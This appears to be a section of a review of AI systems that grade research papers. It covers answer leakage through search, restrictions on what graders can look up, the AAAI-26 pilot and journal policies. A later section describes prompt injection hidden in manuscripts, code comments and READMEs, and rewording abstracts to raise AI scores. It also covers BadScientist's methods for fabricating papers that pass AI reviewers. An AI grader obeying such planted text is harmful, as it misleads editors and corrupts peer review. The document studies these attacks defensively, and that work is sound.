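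Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 with no detected leakage (20.8%). The two sets differ in their questions, so some of the gap may come from difficulty. The agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could account for at most two points. The same comparison on MedMCQA gives a negative difference, although far more of its answers leaked. The 4% is therefore a rough estimate, and rerunning the same questions, as Han and colleagues did, would measure the inflation better.

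A model can often find leaked answers without scoring much higher because of them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored only two points higher with search (99%) than without it (97%).

### From exam questions to manuscripts

The closest parallel to grading a paper is a smaller test by Wang and colleagues of Valyu, an agent that searches selected professional sources instead of the whole web. Valyu retrieved no leaked answers for 100 questions from MedQA. PubMedQA's questions are drawn from research articles in PubMed, a database that Valyu searches, and Valyu retrieved leaked answers for 65 of 100 of them, according to the paper's appendix (its main text gives 78%). The risk of leakage depends on how much the searchable sources overlap with the material used to write the test.

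That overlap is hard for a paper grader to avoid. To judge whether a result is new, the grader has to search the literature on the paper's subject, which includes the published version. The published version's title and abstract will often match the grader's query better than those of any other paper. Leakage could therefore be more common than in medical questions, but nobody seems to have measured how often a grader with an open search finds the published version or the reviewers' reports.

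Finding one leak probably makes a grader more likely to find another, as it did for question-answering agents. In four of the five question sets that Wang and colleagues analysed for this, an agent that had found the text of a question became 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely, at each later step, to find its answer. A grader that opens an article's page on a journal's website may find a link to the reviewers' reports.

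The accuracy figures for multiple-choice questions do not carry over to grading papers. A multiple-choice question has one right option, and an agent that finds it only has to copy it. A set of reviewers' reports may contain 25 criticisms, some of them trivial or wrong, and the grader still has to choose among them. The figure of nine out of ten in the recall example is an assumption, and the real gain could be much smaller.

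Detection would also have to work differently. The middle detector looks for text that a page shares with the question, but a grader already has the manuscript. Another copy of the same version gives it no new information, while a revised version does, even though the two versions may share most of their sentences. A grader can also restate a reviewer's criticism in its own words, and its review would then look the same as one it had worked out for itself. A tester would have to check the log for the pages the grader opened and the search excerpts it received.

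Fair and unfair help are also harder to tell apart when grading papers. In a medical test, looking up a disease is legitimate research, but looking up the answer key is not. Whether a grader should find a later paper that refutes the manuscript depends on the purpose of the grading. An editor who wants to know whether the result is true today should want the grader to find it, but a researcher comparing the grader with the reviewers of 2022 should not, because those reviewers could not have read it.

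## Restricting what the grader can look up, and what that costs

To compare a grader fairly with the 2022 reviewers, a researcher has to keep the grader from seeing later material. With each method, some of that material can still get through, and most methods also block pages that the grader needs for legitimate checks.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
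| Block list (withholds pages from named sites) | The published version and reviewers' reports on those sites | Copies elsewhere, later papers, downloads outside the search tool | All the other literature on those sites |
| Date filter (admits only material dated before a chosen day) | Most pages that first appeared later | Old pages with new content, wrong dates | Older work with a recent or missing date |
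| Frozen collection of documents | Anything added after the collection was made | Unwanted material already in it | Work to build it, gaps in coverage |
| No network | All retrieval | What the model remembers | Novelty and citation checks, missing libraries and data |
| Unpublished manuscripts | The published version and reports, which don't exist yet | Earlier drafts and discussion online | A long wait for human reviews, risks to confidentiality |
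| Inspection of search logs | Nothing, but it identifies affected runs | Leaks in hidden or incomplete logs | Time, and often a second run |

### Blocking the publisher's sites

In the Nature-family study, Kim and colleagues blocked nature.com, researchsquare.com, springer.com and springerlink.com. They changed the search tool to drop any result from these domains before it reached the agent, so the agent saw neither the page nor the excerpt that a search engine normally shows.

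They write that the prompt repeated the ban because an agent might try to reconstruct blocked content and the filter can't stop it from sending queries. But the reviewer prompt they print doesn't include the ban. It appears instead in the prompt for the AI meta-reviewer, which scores reviews on PeerReview Bench. Either the printed reviewer prompt is incomplete or the filter was the only barrier.

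The filter has several gaps. The publishers released the papers and the reviewers' reports under a licence that lets anyone repost them, so copies may exist in public archives, in university repositories and on authors' websites. Later papers can also describe or criticise a published result. The 2024 paper that Claude Opus 4.5 cited against the neural-network wavefunction appeared in *Physical Review B*, whose site is not blocked.

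The agents could also reach the network through their terminal. They were instructed to download datasets and install missing libraries when a program didn't run, and the filter did not cover those downloads. An agent could come across the published version of the paper this way, since a dataset's page often links to it. A stricter test would send all traffic through one gateway that applies the same block list to every request.

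When Kim and colleagues describe these restrictions, they don't mention checking the agents' logs for pages that got past the filter. Their overlap results suggest that copying was uncommon, since an agent made about the same share of a human reviewer's criticisms as another human did. If the agents had regularly read the reviewers' reports, that share would probably have been much higher, even with a limit of five criticisms. Occasional leaks could still have gone unnoticed.

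The block also removed a large part of the legitimate literature. If an earlier paper in *Nature Communications* had already reported a manuscript's main result, the agent could not have opened it on the journal's site and might have accepted a false claim of novelty. This could matter often, because most of the manuscripts later appeared in that journal and some of the closest earlier work probably appeared there too.

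A narrower rule would block each paper's published version, matched by title and identifier, and any page that shares long passages with the manuscript. The grader would lose little, since it already has the manuscript. The rule would have to block the reviewers' reports separately because they share few sentences with the paper.

The opposite approach is to allow only named sources. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer searches only the preprint server arXiv. In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng expect it to be less accurate in fields that publish little on arXiv.

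### Why page dates are unreliable

The CMU Paper Reviewer, a public service from Kim and colleagues, has an optional date cut-off for citations. The author enters the manuscript's publication date, or the service looks for it online. The service then marks each reference as earlier or later than the manuscript and can forbid later ones.

This would catch the wavefunction criticism but not the one about PolyBERT. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the option applies to what the review cites, not what the agent reads, so an agent could also take an objection from a later paper and support it with an older reference.

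Filtering the search itself is stricter, but it depends on the search engine knowing how old a page's content is. Researchers often test forecasting models on past events and use a date filter to hide the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 forecasting questions with known answers, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They then had a language model rate how much information from after that day each page contained.

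| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cut-off | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggested the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's rating matched the human rating on 76.1% of the 134 pages that people had rated, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. The exact percentages are uncertain as a result, but the failure is far too common for rating errors alone to explain it.

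Some pages had changed since they first appeared. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, the filter returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an outcome. If the question is whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, a timeline of their conflict that runs to 2025 and lists no war gives the answer.

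Scientific literature has similar problems. A link to an arXiv paper normally opens the latest version, so a paper first posted in 2022 may contain text from 2024. A journal's page for an old article may list later corrections and the papers that cite it. The leakage rate could still be lower than in forecasting, because a finished PDF doesn't change the way a news page does.

Older cut-off dates leaked more. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. This is a problem for tests on old manuscripts, which researchers like to use because expert reviews are available and what happened to the papers is known.

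El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that strongly suggested or gave the answer. All 93 had at least one page that gave the answer, so the difference measures how much a leak helps when it occurs. The average inflation would be smaller across a full set of questions, including those without such a page.

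### A frozen collection

El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live search with saved, time-stamped copies of web pages, but did not test this. A collection saved in 2022 can't contain a paper from 2024. It also gives every grader the same documents and lets other researchers repeat the test. But if a researcher assembles the collection today, each document needs a reliable date, which brings back the problem with date filters.

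The order of search results can leak information too. The forecasting group FutureSearch uses live Google results to rank pages but returns only those in its saved collection. The pages are old, but their order reflects what people consider relevant now. A paper grader using such a search could find a paper that nobody noticed in 2022 ranked first because it later became famous. The grader would then seem better at finding related work than a reviewer could have been at the time.

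Even a small, carefully chosen collection can contain answers, as Valyu found in its own database. A collection for testing paper graders has to leave out the published versions of the test papers. It also has to be broad, because a gap can make an old idea look new.

### Search off, or no network at all

Teo and colleagues switched off the literature search in Multi-Layered Review when they tested it on withdrawn papers, because the search might have found the withdrawal notices. In one notice, the author wrote only that Lemma 9 contained a flaw. Finding this notice would have given the grader the flaw's location before it read the proof.

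Losing search probably mattered little here, since most of the papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and many of their errors could be found in the proofs themselves. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4, may have been trained on some of the withdrawal notices, because it came out in 2025 and the collection covers papers withdrawn up to September 2024. But Multi-Layered Review found at most about a quarter of the errors, so it can't have used many of those notices.

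Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can do computer-science research. For nearly all of its 48 tasks, they took the code released with a paper, deleted the part that implemented the paper's contribution, and asked an agent to write a better version. Because the agent could download the original code from an open network, its sandbox connects only to a relay, which passes on the agent's requests to the language model and the code it submits. A separate judge holds the original code and the hidden tests. This setup restricts the agent being graded rather than the grader, but a paper grader needs the same restriction when researchers are testing it.

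A model may still remember the deleted code from training. One task guards against this by requiring the new code to run in at most 96% of the original's time with almost the same video quality, so an exact copy would fail. Tests that compare a grader with human reviewers lack this protection, because a criticism the grader remembers still counts as a match.

Without network access, a grader also can't fetch missing libraries or data, but testers can prepare these for each paper in advance. To provide the literature as well, they would have to build a frozen collection of papers.

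### Manuscripts that nobody has published yet

The tester can leave search on if the manuscript is new. The tester runs the grader on the day of submission, stores its review and compares it with the human reviews when they arrive. On that day there is no published version to find, and the model can't have learned the journal's decision in training. The sample can also include manuscripts that the journal later rejects, which the Nature-family study could not include. An earlier draft may still be online with readers' comments, though the human reviewers could have found those too.

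The human reviews may take months to arrive. Once a manuscript and its reviews are online, they can leak into a test of the next model, so the researchers have to keep collecting new manuscripts.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. *ScholarPeer* warns that graders with web search send unpublished manuscripts through outside model and search services. Even a short query can reveal a paper's idea, so the tester needs the authors' permission and services that don't keep the data. This is easier when volunteers submit their own drafts, as the students in the PaperDoctor study did, but those drafts usually have no journal reviews for comparison.

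### Checking the logs afterwards

A log of searches and opened pages doesn't prevent leakage, but it can show which runs to repeat or exclude. In their study of medical questions, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's answers just before and just after it retrieved a leaked answer. On MedQA, 8% were right before and 90% after. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because they counted a step with no answer as wrong, but it shows how a log can link a page to a change in the result.

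The same method would suit the graders in the Nature-family study, who were told to list possible criticisms before searching the literature. A tester could compare that list with the final review and check which pages the grader opened before adding each new criticism. If a criticism appeared right after the grader opened a reviewer's report, the tester would have good reason to exclude it.

A search for known addresses misses copies on unexpected sites, so the tester also has to check the text of the pages. Commercial agents often don't provide the records needed for this check. For Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues had only the final answers, summaries and addresses of visited pages, not the full sequence of searches. The pages at those addresses may also have changed by the time someone opens them.

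Excluding the affected papers can bias the sample toward obscure ones, because famous papers have more copies online. It is better to block the leaking page and rerun the grader on the same paper.

### What a grader loses without search

A grader without search has to judge novelty from the manuscript and its own memory, so it may accept a claim that an older paper contradicts, or ask for a comparison with a method that is no longer competitive. It also can't easily tell a real cited paper that appeared after the model's training from an invented one, so it risks either calling a real reference fake or missing a fabricated one. Teo and colleagues included a literature search in Multi-Layered Review partly to stop it from calling real work nonexistent or overestimating novelty, but they did not measure how often the search prevented these mistakes.

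*ScholarPeer* provides the most direct evidence on novelty. It compared several graders with and without Google search on 1,786 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2020 to 2025. A language model rated each review from 1 to 10, where 5 means about as good as the strongest points in the human reviews. "Significance" covers how well a review places the paper's contribution in its field, including its novelty.

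| Single-agent grader | Significance, no search | Significance, search | Technical accuracy, no search | Technical accuracy, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.40 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.89 | 4.45 | 4.58 | 4.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.95 | 4.55 | 4.86 | 4.95 |

Six graders made of several agents showed the same pattern. Across all nine, search raised ratings for significance by 0.42 to 0.60 points but for technical accuracy by only 0.09 to 0.24, probably because judging significance depends on other papers, while a grader can find many technical faults in the manuscript itself. Search hardly changed how well the graders' scores matched the human ranking of papers, with correlations rising by at most 0.03.

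These ratings don't show whether the judgments of novelty were right. The AI judge could search the web too, and it may have given higher ratings to reviews that named papers it could look up. On a sample of 100 papers, its ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.53. The graders' search had a cut-off at each paper's submission date, but the audit by El Lahib and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such a limit holds. Some of the gain could therefore come from papers published after that date.

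The full ScholarPeer system has separate agents for surveying the literature, describing the history of the field and finding comparisons missing from the paper. In a test on 200 papers, an AI judge preferred its reviews to those of a rival system 85% of the time. That share fell to 76% without the agent that looks for missing comparisons, and to 79% without the one that surveys the literature. In each case the system could still search in other ways, so these figures don't show how well it would do with no search at all.

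Removing the part that asks and answers questions about the paper lowered the share much more, to 59%. Search was only one part of that step, so retrieving papers seems less important than using them to question the manuscript. Search can also take effort away from the paper itself. According to the judge's comments, the rival was sometimes better at finding internal contradictions, such as mathematically impossible ratios of probabilities. Searching beyond three rounds helped little, because loosely related papers filled the context window.

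The best evidence on citations is still the test with planted errors in astrophysics papers. Skepthical, which has to download cited papers, found far more of the citation errors than any other system. It also differs from the other systems in ways besides retrieval, so the downloads may not explain the whole gap. But a model that has never been given the text of a cited paper can't check whether its results are quoted correctly.

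### Too low with search blocked, too high with search open

Suppose a grader finds a share $r$ of the known faults without search. Let $g$ be what legitimate searching adds and $\ell$ what leaked material adds. Then

$$R_{\text{blocked}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{in use}} = r + g, \qquad R_{\text{open, old papers}} = r + g + \ell.$$

A grader reading a new manuscript can search the earlier literature but can't find a published version of the manuscript. If searching helps, a test that blocks search understates how well the grader works. A test on old papers with unrestricted search overstates it if leaked material, such as the published version, helps the grader.

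In tests by Wang and colleagues, search raised their agent's accuracy on MedXpertQA from 28.5% to 40.6%. The agent retrieved explicit answers to only 23 of the 2,450 questions, so the detected leaks could account for at most about one of the 12 percentage points gained. Blocking search would have hidden a large and mostly legitimate gain.

On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 87.3%, but the agent had found explicit answers to 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right. If they were as hard as the rest, it would have got about 72.5% of them right without search, and the leaks added roughly

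$$0.24 \times (0.95 - 0.725) \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

of the 15-point gain.

For paper graders, either effect could also be negative. Searching can distract a grader from the manuscript, and experts may reject a criticism because it relies on a later paper. The grader's true performance then might not lie between its results with search blocked and with search open. A researcher could check by testing the grader on old manuscripts with search off, restricted and open, and then on a smaller set of new manuscripts with search open. Only the test on new manuscripts matches the conditions under which an editor would use the grader.

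## Graders in use at conferences, and attempts to mislead them

The largest trial of a grader on new manuscripts took place between August and November 2025 at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. All 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one AI review and at least two human reviews. The organisers labelled the AI review as AI-generated, did not let it include a score or recommendation, and did not use it to replace any human reviewer.

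### How the AAAI grader worked

The grader ran on GPT-5. It received each paper as both a PDF and Markdown text, because in early tests the model had misread equations and tables in the PDF. It then assessed the paper in five stages: story (the problem, the contribution and whether the evidence supports it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. Finally, it drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper and revised it.

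According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the workflow had only the anonymous PDF. The model could use Python to test a formula or a few lines of code it had written itself, but it didn't have the authors' programs. Because the grader was manuscript-only, the pilot doesn't show whether inspecting artifacts is useful.

The prompt instructed the model to compare each paper only with published work from leading venues and to disregard preprints. This instruction may have kept some submissions' own preprints out of the reviews, but it did not block access to them. It also meant ignoring relevant work that existed only as a preprint, as is common in AI research.

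The reviews cost less than $1 per paper, paid for with credits that OpenAI donated, and the whole batch took less than 24 hours. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and the organisers read the ones it flagged. The second model didn't have the papers, so it could not catch scientific mistakes. Biswas and colleagues separately checked whether the works cited in 100 reviews existed. Among 1,356 citations, they found one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. The check did not cover whether the reviews described the cited works correctly.

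Biswas and colleagues also tested the grader on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The correctness stage, which could use Python, found 69.4% of the errors in its category, compared with 61.1% for the single prompt, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.058). In the significance category, the stage with web search found 53.2%, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%, so the grader left out some of the errors it had found when it assembled the review.

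### What the survey can and cannot show

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, with answers on a five-point scale. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points they had not considered (0.61) and suggesting better research designs (0.49). They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (0.22). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

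Biswas and colleagues give the number of responses but no response rates. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so authors rated at most 2.5% of those reviews. The committee's more than 28,000 members returned 1,434, so at most about 5% of them rated an AI review. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

The pooled differences are also a poor guide to the size of the preference for AI reviews, because authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 0.5, AI reviews would average about 0.36 and human reviews 0.17, even though neither group preferred AI. The actual preference isn't just a product of this mix, since Biswas and colleagues also found it when they analysed authors and committee members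 separately, and it was stronger among authors.

The respondents also knew which review came from the AI, and nobody checked whether the technical errors they said it found were real. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

The survey also cannot show whether AI reviews improved the conference's decisions, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

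An experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 has the comparison group that the pilot lacked. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating human reviewer to work unassisted, use a language model freely, or use one with structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The experiment does not test reviews that an AI writes alone.

### What journals and conferences allow

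The journal *NEJM AI* gives models a larger part in the decision. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (Zimmer and Bousquet, 2026) describes its fast track, in which the editors aim to decide within seven days using opinions from an associate editor, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The newsletter Scalene (2025) notes that the journal applies the process to selected papers and has published its prompts and the models' responses. Authors and readers can therefore see how the models reached their opinions, which few other journals allow.

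Official use by a journal or conference is one matter, and use by an individual reviewer is another. Conferences have taken different positions on the second:

- ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited use. Reviewers have to disclose it, and anyone who generates or edits part of a review with a model must also submit their own original assessment and the exchanges with the model.
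- ICML 2026 had a policy, called Policy A, that banned AI in reviewing. According to *AI's Latest Casualty*, the conference rejected about 500 submissions because roughly as many reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having a paper considered, had broken it.
- AAMAS's *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2027, from a conference on autonomous agents, require reviewers to treat submissions and all associated materials as strictly confidential.

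An analysis in *Learned Publishing* found that the share of high-impact journals with an explicit position on AI in peer review rose from 77% to 83% between March and August 2025.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that AAAI was sensible to leave out scores and recommendations. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles published that year in 20 leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Those rates can't both be reasonable for the same articles, even though a published article can still need major work. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each manuscript, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

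Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes the opposite tendency. Four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two thirds. The conference had accepted under 25% of its submissions, though the comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of them. Even so, the two studies suggest that a verdict depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request.

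### Instructions hidden in a submission

Researchers supply most of what a grader reads about their paper, so they can influence the result. A language model receives both the editor's instructions and the manuscript as text and may not keep them apart, so it may obey a sentence in the manuscript that is addressed to the grader. Inserting such a sentence is called prompt injection. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with concealed instructions, often in white or microscopic type that a human reader would miss. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026 classes such instructions as research misconduct.

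A grader that opens files can encounter instructions in many more places, including code comments, data files, the output of a program, or a web page that the submission links to. The README file is especially hard to handle because a grader that runs the code is supposed to follow it. The harness therefore has to let the grader follow directions for running a program without letting the same file influence the verdict.

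Running submitted code adds a different danger, because the code can do whatever its environment permits. That might include reading other manuscripts, copying passwords, sending files elsewhere or changing the grader's notes. This could happen without the authors' intent if a library they depend on were compromised. The risk is inferred from how agents work, since the 2026 tests described here all concern text and don't measure how often such attacks occur.

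Authors can also sway a grader without giving it any instruction. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only papers' abstracts and left the science unchanged. The strongest version succeeded in about 38% of cases, and in more than half of the cases where the AI had first recommended rejection. It raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Both are small models, and larger ones may be harder to sway. The rewording took about five minutes and $1 per paper. In another study, cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, rewriting papers without changing their content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

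Biswas and colleagues withheld AAAI's exact prompts to make this kind of optimisation harder, while *NEJM AI* published its own. Keeping prompts secret may protect less than it seems to, because Gal's method worked without knowledge of the reviewing model.

The table lists the main defences. AAAI says that its grader had AI-based and conventional safeguards against hidden prompts and that it tested them against known attacks.

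| What the authors supply | Risk | Defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Rewording raises the score | Ask for criticisms that a person can check, and test the grader on reworded copies | A filter can't easily distinguish manipulation from ordinary editing |
| Hidden text | The model obeys it | Compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page | Instructions in plain sight |
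| README, comments and data files | The model takes their contents as commands | Present them to the model as evidence, and have the harness limit what the agent can do | The model's opinion may still shift |
| Programs | They read, send or alter files | Run them in a disposable sandbox with no passwords and no open network | Misleading output, flaws in the sandbox |

The harness has to enforce the limits in the last two rows, because the model may not follow a prompt that tells it to treat a file as data. If the sandbox contains no passwords, none can be stolen from it even when the model has been misled. AAAI avoided much of this risk by never giving its grader the authors' programs, but an artifact-aware grader can't avoid it that way.

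Another approach is to have agents read the submission and a separate model write the final review from their reports alone. That model may be less exposed to instructions inserted in the paper, although a misled agent can still pass on a misleading report. Teo and colleagues inserted instructions into 50 rejected papers and found that the effect on scores varied between review systems.

The last defence against a manipulated review is a human decision, but that decision isn't fully independent of the grader, because the person making it may have read the review. Gal warns that inflated AI reviews could shift editors from rejection towards acceptance. In the AAAI survey, roughly one committee member in seven said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

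### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of deliberate fraud. It used an agent to write papers about experiments nobody had run, then submitted them to AI reviewers. The papers contained no hidden instructions, and as many as 18% were accepted. The October 2025 preprint reported a maximum of 82.0%, which the final version, from the ACL 2026 conference, replaced with the 18% figure.

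The preprint explains the design. From a topic, the agent invents results, draws figures from them and writes a complete paper. It uses five strategies, separately or together:

1. claim unusually large improvements;
2. choose comparisons that favour the new method;
3. add impressive but invented statistics;
4. polish the presentation;
5. hide a gap in a proof.

Three OpenAI models then reviewed each paper. Jiang and colleagues decided which scores counted as acceptance by calibrating the reviewers on real submissions to ICLR 2025.

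The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. This was possible because the score did not take their comments into account. Each model wrote its comments separately from its ratings on criteria such as methodology, significance and clarity, and the system combined only the ratings and compared the result with a threshold. A reviewer could therefore write that the results looked implausible and still help the paper pass by rating it highly for clarity and significance. An editor who sorted papers by score without reading the comments would miss the warning.

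One remedy is to limit a paper's score, or send the paper to a person, when the reviewer has a serious integrity concern. ResearchArena had a rule limiting the score, but one of its three graders often failed to apply it. Such rules also help only when the reviewer notices the fraud. When Jiang and colleagues tried countermeasures for detecting fabrication, the reviewers detected it barely better than chance.

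Access to artifacts would probably have exposed these papers, given how they were made. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, because their reviewers saw only the paper and could not run experiments. But the agent had run no experiments either, so it would have had no genuine training logs or raw measurements to submit, and any code that produced the numbers would have shown that they were invented. Graders and inspectors with access to the files found this kind of invention in some AI-written papers.

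A forger who expected a grader to check a paper's files would probably invent a program and a log to match the paper. The extra material could expose the fraud, and a full rerun from independently collected data would still be hard to fake. But many honest authors can't supply such a rerun either, so missing files alone are weak evidence of fraud. Checking files would also do little to reveal a gap hidden in a proof.

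### Keeping a manuscript confidential

An unpublished manuscript can leak through the outside model and search services that a grader uses. For AAAI-26, OpenAI agreed with the organisers not to log the model's inputs or outputs, and AAAI says OpenAI could not use submissions for training. No such agreement covers a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a personal account. This is a practical problem, since more than half of the researchers in a survey cited by Verma had used AI tools while reviewing.

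Search is harder to keep confidential, because a query precise enough to find a closely competing paper may reveal the submission's new idea. A grader can search for the general topic instead, but then it is more likely to miss that paper. If the conference keeps its own copy of the literature, precise queries never leave its computers, but a fixed collection has gaps.

Artifacts make leaks more serious because they can include patient records, licensed data or passwords left in a configuration file by mistake. The model receives whatever the agent opens or prints, so if the model runs elsewhere, running the code locally doesn't keep the data local. A hosted grader should receive only files that the authors have cleared for that use, and the sandbox should block outgoing connections so that a submitted program can't send anything out itself.

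### The arguments over deployment

The main argument for using graders is the shortage of reviewers. Zimmer and Bousquet, the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, write that journals often have to contact 30 or 40 people to find two who agree to review. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, argues for using AI as a first reviewer under human oversight. It cites one project that produced more than 400 AI-written economics papers within two months.

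Supporters also point to work that humans skip or do badly. Kohane, who edits *NEJM AI*, writes in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that he expects AI to write better reviews than many of today's reviewers do. At ACL, the computational linguistics conference, reviewers caught many invented references, but the organisers still found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature when they checked the final versions. Adding an AI review would not necessarily have helped. AAAI's grader, for instance, searched for related work but was not designed to verify reference lists.

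One objection is that AI reviews may be too much alike. According to Scalene's summary of his *Nature* article, Giorgio Gilestro argued that models can help validate routine work but can't recognise research that challenges the principles of its field. Scalene's editor, who generally favours AI review, adds that the models may produce well-written but "average" reviews. In the Nature-family study, the three agents repeated each other far more than human reviewers did. At AAAI-26, one model reviewed all 22,977 papers, so any blind spot it had applied to all of them, and an author who learned of one could have exploited it. The human reviews limited the possible damage, which is a reason to keep them even if the AI review is better on average.

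Critics also ask who is accountable for mistakes. *AI's Latest Casualty* argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgment to the person who made it. The United Nations University's *From Months to Days* similarly argues that responsibility stays with the editors who authorise the decision, and that authors need a meaningful way to appeal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do a reviewer's job of improving papers but wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish. AAAI's rules came close to this, since authors could rebut the AI review, human reviewers could consider the rebuttal, and people made every decision.

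When an AI audit of research is published outside journals and conferences, there may be no editor to appeal to. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous web post that appeared shortly before the American midterm elections. Its author used two AI agents to re-examine work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and a third to check the results, and reported a number of problems. Zucman called the promotion of the post a hit job. The post's author had released neither data nor code, so nobody could check the audit.
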